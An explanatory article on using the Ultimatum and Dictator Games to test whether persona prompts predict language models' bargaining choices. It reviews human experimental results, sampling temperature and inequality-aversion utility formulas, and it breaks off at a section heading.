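# Using the Ultimatum Game to Test Whether an LLM's Persona Predicts Its Choices

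## The Ultimatum Game and what a persona test compares

The Ultimatum Game is a bargaining experiment for two players. The proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) reported the first such experiment in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, and economists and psychologists have since published thousands more.

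In recent years, researchers have also given the game to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some researchers first tell the model that it is, for instance, selfish or fair-minded, and then check whether it plays that way. Interpreting such a persona test requires knowing how a selfish or fair player would act, which differs between the proposer and the responder.

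### The rules and the payoffs

*When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026), a study of 17 language models, used a sum of €40. If the proposer offers €8 and the responder accepts, the responder gets €8 and the proposer keeps €32. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. An offer of €20 would give each player €20 if accepted and nothing if rejected. "Offer" always means the responder's share, so €8 out of €40 is an offer of 20%.

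Let *p* be the sum and *y* the offer, and let *d* be 1 if the responder accepts and 0 if not. The proposer receives *d*(*p* − *y*) and the responder receives *dy*. The responder cannot make a counter-offer. The sum is fixed, and if the responder rejects the offer, both players receive nothing.

### What players who care only about money would do

Game theorists solve the game by backward induction, which means starting from the last decision and working towards the first. The responder decides last. A responder who is offered €8 chooses between €8 and nothing, so one who cares only about money accepts. The same holds for any other offer above zero, even €1. If the offer is zero, accepting and rejecting are equally good for this responder.

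If the responder will accept every offer of €1 or more, offering more than €1 only reduces what the proposer keeps. Assuming the players deal in whole euros, the proposer therefore offers €1 and keeps €39. These two plans form the game's subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that each player's plan is the best available from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches.

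That last condition matters because a looser concept, the Nash equilibrium, allows every possible division, as Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in their survey *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*. A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player could gain by changing plans alone. Suppose the responder plans to turn down anything under €20. The proposer's best answer is to offer €20, and the responder, who then collects €20, has no reason to drop the plan. But a responder who cares only about money would not carry out that threat and would accept €8 if the proposer actually offered it.

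People depart from the prediction in both roles, typically offering 40% to 50% and often rejecting offers below 20%. The rejections are harder to explain by self-interest, because a responder who turns down €8 loses €8 and, in a single game with a stranger, gets nothing in return. A proposer who offers €16 or €20 may care about fairness or may simply expect a lower offer to be rejected. A model told to be selfish may therefore still be in character when it offers €16.

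### Taking away the power to reject

The Dictator Game separates those two motives. The proposer, now called the dictator, divides the money, and the other player cannot reject the split. A dictator who cares only about money keeps all €40. If a dictator gives some away, fear of rejection cannot be the reason. So if players give €8 on average as dictators but offer €18 as proposers, the €10 difference is an estimate of how much the threat of rejection adds to their offers.

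In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) ran both games for real money. The outcomes differed significantly, and they concluded that fairness alone could not explain what proposers did. When they ran the games without pay, the Ultimatum Game's outcome did not replicate. This complicates tests on language models, which play for hypothetical money.

The comparison is also imperfect. Güth and Kocher object that most dictator experiments remove the recipient's voice as well as the veto, whereas the proposer in the Ultimatum Game learns when the responder disagrees. They would rather compare the Ultimatum Game with a version in which recipients can refuse their own share and dictators hear of the refusal but keep their own money regardless.

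A more basic problem with models is that some don't offer more when the other player can refuse. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models on both games, with 150 queries for each combination of game, sum and starting wealth. Only five models offered more as proposers than they gave as dictators, when nobody could refuse. The other five gave more as dictators. DeepSeek-R1, one of the first five, gave almost nothing as a dictator, and as a proposer it wrote out reasoning about how little it could offer without risking rejection. Fear of rejection is a plausible explanation for a selfish persona's generous offer in a model like DeepSeek-R1, but not in one that gives more as a dictator. A tester has to run both games on a model to find out which kind it is.

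### One round or many

The argument from backward induction assumes a one-shot game, in which the players meet only once. If the same two people play ten rounds, a responder can make more money by rejecting an offer. Turning down €8 in the first round loses €8, but gains €72 if it raises each of the next nine offers from €8 to €16. Strict backward induction rules out this strategy when both players know which round is the last, because a threat to refuse is empty in that round and therefore in every earlier one. But a responder who thinks the proposer might learn from a refusal still has a selfish reason to refuse, so rejection in repeated play is not clear evidence against a selfish persona.

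To give players practice without letting them build reputations, experimenters change the pairs after every round. Practice alone does not seem to teach people to play the equilibrium. In one such 100-round experiment that Güth and Kocher describe, offers and demands moved quickly towards equal shares.

One-shot play is easy to arrange with a language model. Ferraz and colleagues presented each decision to the model with no memory of earlier ones, so 1,000 runs were 1,000 separate one-shot games. If a tester keeps earlier rounds in the same conversation, the model's later answers can depend on them, and the game becomes a repeated one.

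### A reply to one offer, or a minimum for all of them

There are two common ways to question a responder. One is to present an offer and ask whether the responder accepts it. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) does this with a prompt that states how many of the proposer's 100 tokens are on offer, explains both outcomes and gives the model two options, "Accept" and "Reject". The other is to ask for the minimum acceptable offer before making one. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that requests a single whole number, the least the model would accept out of $100, and explains that any lower offer will be rejected, leaving both players with nothing.

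Asking for the lowest offer a responder would accept yields more information per question than asking about a single offer. An answer of $30 implies a reply to every possible offer, while accepting $20 doesn't show whether the responder would accept $10. This assumes that anyone who accepts $30 would also accept $40. Most people behave that way, though a few reject offers of more than half the money.

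Economists call a reply to an actual offer the direct-response method, and a set of replies fixed in advance the strategy method. Stating a minimum acceptable offer is a compressed form of the strategy method. Researchers have long disputed whether the two methods produce the same behaviour. Brandts and Charness (2011) collected 29 comparisons across various games in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, and 16 showed no difference. But Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, found a difference in the Ultimatum Game. In their laboratory sessions, people who answered an actual offer accepted 18 percentage points more often than people who committed in advance, after adjusting for the size of the offer. The gap was 27 points when the instructions called the players "dictator" and "subject" instead of using neutral names. Chen and Schonger's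 explanation is that people care about more than the payoff from the offer they actually receive. Vowing to refuse an insulting offer may be satisfying in itself, and people lose no money by doing so if they never receive such an offer.

*Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), a much larger experiment, suggests otherwise. More than 8,000 online participants played a reduced Ultimatum Game with a binary choice. Asking responders in advance did not change how often they rejected unfair offers, but they rejected fair offers less often, which the paper interprets as fewer mistakes. The binary choice may explain some of the disagreement, because two possible divisions leave little room to express a precise minimum. Until the disagreement is resolved, it is safer to compare a model's stated minimum with human stated minimums, and a persona run with a baseline run that used the same question.

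### Language models, persona prompts and temperature

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training on a vast body of text, mostly written by people, followed by further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

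A persona prompt is text that the tester places before the game to assign the model a character. Ferraz and colleagues wrote five, graded by selfishness. The mildest includes the sentence "You rarely act in ways that harm others", and the harshest begins "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests". The prompt changes the text from which the model computes its next token, not the model itself, so deleting the prompt removes its effect. For a no-persona baseline, the tester runs the same model in the same game without the prompt. The persona effect is the difference between the model's choices with and without it.

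The software draws tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce an acceptance on one run and a rejection on the next. The sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. A token's probability is proportional to e^(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the model's raw score for the token and *T* is the temperature, so lowering the temperature favours the highest-scoring token and raising it shifts probability to the others.

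Temperature can change a rejection rate a great deal, even when the model and prompt stay the same. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model has an 80% chance of accepting an offer of €8, or odds of 4 to 1. At 0.8 the odds become about 5.7 to 1, and 1,000 runs would contain about 150 rejections. At 0.2 they become 1,024 to 1, and 1,000 runs would contain about one. Ferraz and colleagues ran every model at both 0.2 and 0.8 to check that their results did not depend on the temperature.

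That check is no longer always possible. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, warns that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a user sets, without showing an error message. According to an error message quoted in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, only the default value of 1 is allowed. Testers of such models have to accept the level of randomness the provider has chosen.

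### Persona, self-report and choice

People discussing whether a model "has" a personality often confuse three things. The assigned persona is text that the tester wrote, so it is a fact about the prompt. The self-report is what the model says about its own traits, usually by rating statements in a questionnaire. The choice is the offer the model makes, or whether it accepts or rejects another player's offer.

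A persona can change a model's questionnaire answers much more than its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) measured models before and after giving them personas built around a particular trait. A self-regulation persona sharply raised self-reported self-regulation, with estimated effects of about 2.2 to 2.9. The personas had little effect on behaviour in tasks that measured risk-taking and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user). Whether a model had received a persona could be reliably predicted from its questionnaire answers but not from its behaviour. That comparison was somewhat uneven, because it used six self-reported traits but only one behavioural measure, and neither task was a bargaining game.

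Ferraz and colleagues found a similar split within the Ultimatum Game, but in only one role. Selfish personas made far fewer fair offers than unselfish ones. As responders, however, the models accepted an offer of €8 about 80% of the time whatever the persona, even though the reasons they wrote for their decisions changed to suit the character. These written reasons are closer to self-report than to choice.

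A tester therefore has to check both whether the assigned persona predicts the model's choices and whether the model's self-report predicts them. A model might receive a selfish persona, rate itself as selfish, and then offer €20 out of €40. Its self-report would agree with its persona, but neither would have predicted the offer. The tester can also check the self-report of a model with no assigned persona, because such a model will still fill in a questionnaire.

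Comparing a model's offers with people's doesn't answer either question. A model that offered 45% under every persona would look very human but show no persona effect.

### Why testers chose this game

The game suits the purpose because it has two roles, which let a tester try a single persona on two quite different decisions, and because the choices are numbers or a plain yes or no, so nobody has to judge whether prose sounds selfish. Testers can also compare the results with a large body of research on human players. When Güth and Kocher searched Google Scholar for "ultimatum bargaining" in 2013, they got more than 24,000 results. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes the game as a standard testbed for the economic behaviour of language models. But that research is also a weakness, because developers train models on text that includes accounts of the game and of how people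 play it. BFI's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), a research brief on work by the economists Douglas Araujo and Harald Uhlig, suggests that models may show fairness and reject low offers because human text dominates their training data. Polachek and colleagues noticed references to training material in the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote out before its offers. When a model offers €16 out of €40, the offer may be based on the responder's likely reaction, or it may repeat one of the best-known results in behavioural economics, and a tester cannot tell which from the number alone.

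## What people offer and reject

### The first experiment and the averages since

In the 1982 experiment by Güth and colleagues, 21 pairs of players divided sums of between 4 and 10 German marks. The economist Armin Falk gives the main results in his lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. The average offer was 37% of the sum, and the most common was half, which seven proposers chose. Responders rejected two offers, one of them 1.20 marks out of 4. A week later, the average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five offers.

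*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 sets of results from 37 papers and 25 countries. The average offer was 40% of the money, and the average rejection rate was 16%. Groups varied widely, with average offers from 26% to 58% and rejection rates from zero to 40%.

Most of these players were students bargaining over small sums; the median was $10. Of the 75 results, 28 came from the United States, and almost two-thirds came from groups made up mainly of economics or business students. Oosterbeek and colleagues left out experiments with imaginary money.

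Studies that asked responders in advance for a minimum acceptable offer had rejection rates about 13 percentage points higher than other studies, after adjusting for the size of the offers and other features of the study. Offers were also about two points higher. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns people to one format or the other, because the studies may have differed in other ways, but the difference in rejection rates is in the same direction as in Chen and Schonger's laboratory result. Players new to the game offered about three points more than experienced ones, which fits the second-week results in Germany.

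### Rejection rates by size of offer

To judge whether a model's response to an offer of €8 out of €40 is typical, a tester needs the rejection rate for offers of about 20%. An overall rejection rate of 16% is a poor guide to how people treat low offers, because proposers make few of them.

Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, recruited 141 pairs of students at Gadjah Mada University in Yogyakarta, Indonesia. They played two rounds, with a different partner each time. The first round was always for 5,000 rupiah, about $2.50 at the exchange rate but worth roughly $10 to $15 in local purchasing power. In the second round, some pairs played for 5,000 rupiah again, some for 40,000 and some for 200,000, which was about three times what a participant typically spent in a month. Another group played for 5,000 and then 200,000 rupiah of imaginary money.

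Cameron fitted a straight line to the responders' decisions, with adjustments for the round and the stakes. Each additional 10 percentage points of the sum raised the chance of acceptance by about 11 points. The line implies these rejection rates:

| Offer | 5,000 rupiah, real, first round | 200,000 rupiah, real, second round | 200,000 rupiah, imaginary, second round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 57% | 46% | 80% |
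| 20% | 46% | 35% | 68% |
| 30% | 34% | 24% | 57% |
| 40% | 23% | 12% | 46% |
| 50% | 12% | 1% | 34% |

These figures are estimates from a model, not counts of what responders did at each offer. The model fits a straight line, so it cannot show a sudden change in behaviour, such as nearly everyone accepting an equal split but many refusing anything less. It also assumes that a larger share has the same effect in all three columns. The figures for 50% are therefore less trustworthy than the general pattern.

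Even without the model, acceptance rates differ greatly between real and imaginary money. Responders playing for imaginary money accepted 47% of offers in the first round and 55% in the second, while those playing for the same sums in real money accepted 79% and 90%. The average offers were not significantly different, although imaginary offers varied more. Cameron concluded that experimenters need to use real money. Each group played in its own session, so differences between the groups might explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, since it exceeds 30 points in both rounds.

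This makes it hard to choose which human results to compare with a language model's. There are more results from paid players, and they are better evidence of how people behave when something is at stake. But unpaid players are closer to the model's situation, and in Cameron's experiment they rejected offers far more often.

### Higher stakes

A common objection to the early experiments was that responders gave up only a few dollars to make a point. If so, they should reject less often as the sum grows, and Cameron found some evidence that they do. Responders were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a given share when the second round was for 200,000 rupiah than when it was for 5,000 rupiah again. Comparing second rounds removes the effect of having already played once. The difference was barely significant in a one-sided test.

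Some people still refused large sums. One responder turned down 41,000 rupiah, which was about as much as he spent in a month.

Proposers did not take advantage of the change. Their average offer in the second round was 42% with 200,000 rupiah at stake and 40% with 5,000. Cameron attributes this to the different risks the two players face. A responder who rejects a large offer is certain to give up a large amount, while a proposer who lowers an offer might keep more money or might lose everything, and that loss grows with the sum at stake. *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016) describes the same opposing pressures and suggests they are one reason experiments on stakes have not produced a clear common result.

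*Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) tested much larger sums with 916 villagers in Northeast India. The sums ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees ($0.41 to $410), or from about an hour and a half to 1,600 hours of work at local wages. As the sum rose, proposers offered a smaller share of it but more money. Responders became less likely to reject a given share, and at the highest stakes the rejection rate was close to zero.

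*On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog summary of the paper, gives the counts. Responders rejected one of 24 offers when about a year's income was at stake, compared with more than a quarter of offers when the stakes were about a month's income. So most of the drop came at a level of stakes that few other experiments have reached. The rejection rate at a year's income is also imprecise, because one rejection in 24 offers is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 21%.

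The wording of the Indian instructions makes the offers hard to use as a general benchmark. Andersen and colleagues wanted to observe many low offers, so they told proposers that a responder trying to earn as much as possible should accept any positive amount. They used this wording at every stake, so it does not by itself explain why behaviour changed as the sums grew. But it probably made offers lower than neutral instructions would have.

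Polachek and colleagues gave ten language models nearly the same instructions as the Indian participants. Four models consistently offered a larger share than the participants did, two consistently offered a smaller one, and the other four offered a larger or smaller share depending on the stakes. Using the same wording made the comparison fair, but the participants had just read an argument for offering very little, so the result doesn't show that the four generous models were more generous than people in general.

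Raising the stakes hardly changes offers, at least within the range most experimenters can afford. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants. Higher stakes lowered offers in the Ultimatum Game by a negligible 0.02 standard deviations and giving in the Dictator Game by 0.14. Slonim and Roth (1998) multiplied the stakes by 25 in the Slovak Republic, from about $1.90 to $48.40, which had no effect on proposers according to Larney and colleagues. However, Cameron notes that the Slovak players repeated the game, and those playing for high stakes may have learned over time to offer less.

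### Differences between cultures

Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) ran the game in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. According to Oosterbeek and colleagues, offers were highest in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, lower in Tokyo and lowest in Jerusalem. Roth and colleagues also ran a market experiment in all four cities, and players behaved similarly across them. They argued that if language, currency or the person running the session had caused the differences in bargaining, the market results should have differed too, and concluded that the differences were cultural.

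Oosterbeek and colleagues point out that the study behind that conclusion used only one city per country, so nobody can tell whether Pittsburgh differs more from Jerusalem than from New York. Later studies give some reason to doubt that conclusion. Buchan, Croson and Johnson (1999) compared students in Pennsylvania and Tokyo and found the opposite order, with higher offers in Japan. Okada and Riedl (1999) found no difference between Vienna and Kyoto.

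Henrich, Boyd and colleagues looked much further afield. They ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, including groups of foragers, herders and small farmers, and published the first results in 2001 and a full account in 2005. The lowest average offer in Oosterbeek and colleagues' data, 26%, came from the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon. The highest, 58%, came from the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The table shows a selection of their averages by country, several of which rest on a single group:

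| Place | Sets of results | Mean offer | Rejection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Peru | 1 | 26% | 5% |
| Spain | 1 | 27% | 29% |
| Mongolia | 2 | 36% | 5% |
| Bolivia | 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Papua New Guinea | 2 | 41% | 34% |
| Eastern United States | 22 | 41% | 17% |
| Paraguay | 1 | 51% | 0% |

Low offers do not always lead to many rejections. Proposers among the Machiguenga of Peru and in Spain offered almost the same share on average, but Machiguenga responders rejected one offer in 21, while Spanish responders rejected almost three in ten. Generous offers are sometimes rejected too. The Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected some offers of more than half. Henrich and colleagues explained this by local customs of gift-giving. Accepting a large gift there can oblige a person to repay it and gives them lower status than the giver until they do, so a generous offer from a stranger may be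 unwelcome.

Offers were also higher in societies where people relied more on markets. One possible reason is that people who often trade with strangers have shared expectations about how to treat them. But the 15 societies differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot establish this.

Oosterbeek and colleagues tested other explanations on their larger set of countries. National income, income inequality, and survey measures of trust, individualism and attitudes to competition predicted neither offers nor rejections. The exception was respect for authority, which went with lower offers but not with fewer rejections, though they had data on it for only 13 countries.

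When they grouped the results by region, they found significant differences in rejections but not in offers. Responders in Asia rejected more than those in the United States, and responders in the western United States rejected less than those in the east. But these regions are broad. South America includes both Peru, where offers averaged 26%, and Paraguay, where they averaged 51%, so a regional average hides the differences that Henrich and colleagues found. Asia includes Japan, Indonesia, Mongolia and Papua New Guinea, and the high rejection rate of the Au and Gnau may explain part of the region's higher rate.

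In *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich ran the game in two villages on Yasawa Island, Fiji, and with undergraduates at Emory University in Atlanta. Responders in both places committed to their decisions in advance. The villagers were much less willing than the students to reject low offers, and most accepted an offer of zero, which would be very unusual for an American responder.

### Strategic and generous offers

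Where many people care about fairness, even a selfish proposer might offer nearly half, according to the CORE Econ textbook unit *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*.

Cameron's fitted line allows an estimate of the most profitable offer. For a sum of 5,000 rupiah, it puts the chance that a responder accepts a share *s* at 0.316 + 1.137*s*. The proposer keeps 1 − *s* if the responder accepts, so the proposer's average income, as a fraction of the sum, is

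(1 − *s*)(0.316 + 1.137*s*).

Proposers earn the most on average, 46% of the sum, when they offer about 36%. An offer of 10% earns them only 39% because responders reject it so often, and an equal split earns 44%. In this group, a proposer who cared only about money and knew how often responders reject each offer would offer more than a third of the sum, and would lose little by offering half.

To see how much of an offer is strategic, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) had students play the Ultimatum Game and the Dictator Game with $10 and $100. Proposers in the Ultimatum Game offered 45% of $10 and 41% of $100, while dictators gave 33% and 25%. The threat of rejection therefore added about 12 percentage points at the lower stake and 16 at the higher one, but these estimates are rough because each condition had around 20 decisions.

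The spread of offers differed more between the Ultimatum Game and the Dictator Game than the average did. With $10 at stake, every proposer in the Ultimatum Game offered between 20% and 50%. Dictators gave anything from nothing to the entire sum. The responder's power to reject seems to lead people with quite different attitudes to make similar offers, which makes the Dictator Game better at revealing those attitudes. Responders rejected only one of 39 offers, an offer of 10%.

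Larney and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel in which dictators gave 28% on average and gave nothing 36% of the time. That average is about 12 percentage points below the 40% that Oosterbeek and colleagues report for the Ultimatum Game. Fear of rejection explains some of what proposers offer, but most people give something even when the other player can't reject it.

The link between offers and fear of rejection is weaker in some small-scale societies. Mongolian proposers offered 36% on average, even though responders rejected only 5% of offers. They may have overestimated the risk of rejection or followed a custom of sharing that had little to do with punishment.

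### Who makes the offer and what the players know

If people reject low offers partly to punish someone who has treated them badly, they should be more tolerant when nobody chose the offer.

In *When social outcomes aren't fair*, Blount (1995) tested whether people's willingness to accept a low offer depends on whether somebody intended the inequality. Participants stated the lowest amount they would accept, either from a person who stood to keep the rest or from a random device that set the division. They were willing to accept less from the device, even though another participant still stood to receive the rest and the resulting inequality was the same.

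Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003) found a similar difference in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*. Their participants rejected low offers more often when they believed a person had made them than when a computer had. They still rejected some low offers from the computer, so punishing a person's intentions cannot be the only motive.

For a language model, the prompt determines who the other player is. It might describe a human stranger, a computer program, or just "Player A". Results from games between people are a suitable comparison if the proposer is described as a person, but a doubtful one if it is described as a program. If the prompt doesn't specify which the proposer is, the tester can't know which comparison is right.

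Other details of the set-up can also change human behaviour, including several that Larney and colleagues tried to keep out of their meta-analysis. People give away less in the Dictator Game when they have earned the money than when the experimenter hands it to them. In the Ultimatum Game, responders who do not know the total accept lower offers, and proposers offer less when they know the responder is uninformed. Describing the proposer as taking money from the responder, instead of giving some away, may also affect the result. A tester who changes one of these details while rewriting a prompt also changes the appropriate human benchmark.

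### Choosing people to compare a model with

The human rejection rate for an offer of €8 out of €40 varies between groups and experiments. On Cameron's line, the rate for Indonesian students ranges from 35% to 68%, depending on the stakes and whether the money is real. Most Yasawan villagers would presumably accept the offer, since they accepted even offers of zero. The models that Ferraz and colleagues tested rejected it about 20% of the time, which is less often than the students and probably more often than the villagers.

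A tester can still make a useful comparison by choosing a particular group of people and matching the conditions as closely as possible, including the sum at stake, the kind of question asked and the information players had about each other. Making that comparison also means reporting who those people were in enough detail for another researcher to check the benchmark, such as "students in Yogyakarta playing one round for 5,000 rupiah" rather than just "humans".

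Individual choices, where available, are more useful than an average. An average offer of 40% could come from a group in which everyone offers 40%, or from one in which half the proposers offer 50% and half offer 30%. A model that offers 40% on every run would match both groups' average but only the first group's behaviour. Oosterbeek and colleagues could not make this distinction for most of the experiments they collected, because the papers usually did not report how widely offers varied.

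## Working out what each persona should do

Suppose a tester tells a model that it is selfish and then offers it €8 out of €40. If the model accepts, the tester can say that a selfish player takes whatever money is available. If it rejects the offer, the tester can say that a selfish player resents someone else getting €32. Both explanations sound reasonable, so neither choice could show that the persona failed to predict the model's behavior.

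To avoid this, the tester has to write down the expected choice before running the game. The proposer and the responder need separate predictions, because a trait that makes someone offer less may also make them accept more offers. The tester can make these predictions with a utility function, which economists use to give each outcome a score, on the assumption that the player chooses the option with the highest score. To write one, the tester has to define "selfish" or "fair" precisely enough to rule some choices out, and this helps even if the language model doesn't calculate such a score.

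### A formula for disliking inequality

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a utility function for people who want money but also dislike unequal outcomes. Let *x* be the player's own payoff and *z* the other player's. The player's utility is

*U* = *x* − α max(*z* − *x*, 0) − β max(*x* − *z*, 0).

The α term applies when the player is behind, and a larger α means that the player minds being behind more. The β term works the same way when the player is ahead. Both α and β are zero for someone who cares only about money.

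A player with α = 1 would give up €1 to reduce a richer player's payoff by €2. With α = 4, the player would give up €1 for a reduction of only €1.25. A player who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping €1 and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, the player would throw €1 away to reduce the lead. Fehr and Schmidt find this implausible, so they keep β below 1. They also assume that β is never larger than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

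### When a responder should reject

A rejection leaves both players with nothing, so its utility is zero. Accepting €8 leaves the responder €24 behind the proposer and has a utility of

8 − α(32 − 8) = 8 − 24α.

The responder therefore accepts €8 only if α is at most 1/3.

The same reasoning works for any sum. If the offer is a share *s* of less than half, the proposer is ahead by 1 − 2*s*, and accepting is at least as good as rejecting when

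*s* − α(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, which means *s* ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

The right-hand side is the responder's minimum acceptable offer. It is 25% when α is 0.5, 33% when α is 1 and 44% when α is 4. It stays below 50% however large α becomes, so these responders always accept an equal split. They also accept anything above half, because when β is below 1 the extra money outweighs the discomfort of being ahead. The formula therefore cannot explain why the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected some generous offers.

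The minimum does not depend on β, so a tester cannot use how a player feels about having more than others to predict whether the player will reject €8.

The formula also leaves out the proposer's intentions. In Blount's experiment, people accepted lower offers from a random device than from a person, and Fehr and Schmidt take this to mean that a responder's α can differ between the two situations. A tester using the formula should describe the proposer the same way on every run.

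### Why a selfish proposer may offer half

If a proposer is sure of acceptance, handing over €1 costs the proposer €1 and narrows the gap between the players by €2, which is worth 2β. If β exceeds 0.5, the gain is larger than the cost, so the proposer keeps giving until the shares are equal. If β is below 0.5, the proposer offers as little as the responder will accept.

This rule implies that dictators give either half or nothing, but about 60% of the people who played dictator in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest a version in which the discomfort of being ahead grows faster than the lead, which would produce these intermediate gifts.

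Most proposers can't be sure that the responder will accept. Suppose a game allows only two offers, €8 and €20, and responders always accept €20. A selfish proposer who expects responders to accept €8 with probability *q* earns €32*q* on average from the low offer and €20 from the equal split. The low offer earns more on average only if *q* is above 20/32, or 62.5%.

Acceptance rates among people fall on both sides of that figure. Calvillo and Burgeno (2015), in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, offered Californian students $2 out of $10, the same 20% share, and told them that some participants would receive real money. In the first study, 54% accepted. In the second, students each answered 20 offers and accepted 27% of the $2 ones. In a German study with imaginary money, described below, 81% accepted €8 out of €40. Offering €8 out of €40 would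 earn a proposer an average of €17.40 at the 54% rate, €8.60 at the 27% rate and €25.90 at the 81% rate. A selfish proposer who knew these rates would offer €20 to the Californians and €8 to the Germans.

The tester therefore has to ask the model how likely it thinks the responder is to accept €8. A selfish persona that offers €20 is in character if it thinks €8 has a 40% chance of being accepted, but not if it thinks the chance is 90%, unless it also dislikes risk. Asking in separate runs is safer, because asking before the offer may prompt the model to think strategically, and asking afterwards may produce an answer that justifies the offer. But separate runs show only what the persona expects on average, not what it expected when it made a particular offer.

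A proposer who cares somewhat about fairness needs a higher chance of acceptance to prefer the low offer. That offer is worth *q*(32 − 24β) to them, so with β = 0.25 it beats the equal split only if *q* is above 77%. With β = 0.5, it only matches the equal split even if acceptance is certain. An offer of €20 could therefore come from a selfish proposer who doubts that a low offer would be accepted, or from a fair-minded one who is confident that it would be.

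When proposers can choose any offer, a selfish proposer often does best by offering well above the minimum. Fehr and Schmidt, for example, assumed a population in which 30% of responders accept anything, 30% insist on at least a quarter, 30% on at least a third, and 10% on at least 44%. With €40 to divide, offering a quarter earns the proposer €18 on average, offering a third earns €24, and offering 44%, which everyone accepts, earns about €22. A selfish proposer would therefore offer a third. Fehr and Schmidt chose these proportions to fit existing Ultimatum Game results, so they are not independent evidence, but a third is close to the 36% implied by Cameron's Indonesian data.

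### Spite and altruism

Some people like having more than others, which corresponds to a negative β. Fehr and Schmidt accept that such people exist but leave them out because they would hardly change the outcomes of the games in their paper. A persona test has to include them, since a prompt can easily describe a character who enjoys seeing others lose.

A simple formula for spite is

*U* = *x* − γ*z*,

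where γ measures how much the player dislikes the other's gain. Accepting €8 has a utility of 8 − 32γ, so a spiteful responder rejects it if γ exceeds 0.25. The minimum acceptable offer is a share of γ/(1 + γ).

For any value of α, a spiteful player with γ = α/(1 + α) has the same minimum as a player who dislikes inequality. For example, a responder with α = 1 and a responder with γ = 0.5 both insist on a third. Because the two types would give the same answer to every possible offer, a tester can't tell from even a complete set of responder decisions whether a persona is fair-minded or spiteful.

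A spiteful proposer may offer less than a selfish one, though. Giving money away both lowers its own payoff and raises the responder's, which it dislikes. Rejection also matters less to it because the responder gets nothing either. With γ = 0.5, an accepted offer of €8 has a utility of 32 − 4 = 28, and an equal split has a utility of 20 − 10 = 10. The low offer is worth making if the chance of acceptance is above about 36%, compared with 62.5% for a selfish proposer.

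Altruism reverses the sign, giving *U* = *x* + λ*z* with λ above zero. Accepting €8 has a utility of 8 + 32λ, which is always positive, so an altruist never rejects it. Fehr and Schmidt make the same point when they reject altruism as an explanation of how people play this game. Mild altruism does not guarantee an equal split. With λ = 0.5, a proposer would still offer €8 if the chance of acceptance were above 83%. The equal split is better than offering €8 whatever chance of acceptance the proposer expects only when λ exceeds 1, meaning that the player values the other's money more than their own.

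### Predictions for each role

The table applies these formulas to a game in which the only possible offers are €8 and €20 out of €40. The dictator column gives the prediction for the Dictator Game with the same two options.

| Persona | Assumption | Dictator | Proposer | Responder offered €8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | α = β = 0 | €8 | €8 if the expected chance of acceptance is above 62.5%, otherwise €20 | Accepts |
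| Fair: shares equally but tolerates unfairness | β > 0.5, α < 1/3 | €20 | €20 | Accepts |
| Fair: shares equally and punishes unfairness | β > 0.5, α > 1/3 | €20 | €20 | Rejects |
| Generous | λ > 1 | €20 | €20 | Accepts |
| Spiteful | γ > 0.25 | €8 | €8 if the expected chance of acceptance is 50% or more, and at lower chances if the spite is stronger | Rejects |

Selfish and generous responders both accept €8, for opposite reasons, so a tester who finds no difference between them has seen the model do what both characters would do. Only a persona that punishes unfairness or enjoys harming others should raise the rejection rate. A selfish persona that rejects €8 is out of character if its prompt mentions only money.

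The table also shows that a game with two offers can't distinguish a generous persona from a fair one that tolerates unfairness, because they make identical choices throughout. To separate them, the tester would have to allow offers above half, which a generous proposer with λ above 1 would make but a fair one would not. Asking responders for the lowest offer they would accept also gives finer predictions. In whole euros, a selfish responder should name €1 at most, and one with α = 1 should name €14.

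### Why "fair" does not settle the responder's choice

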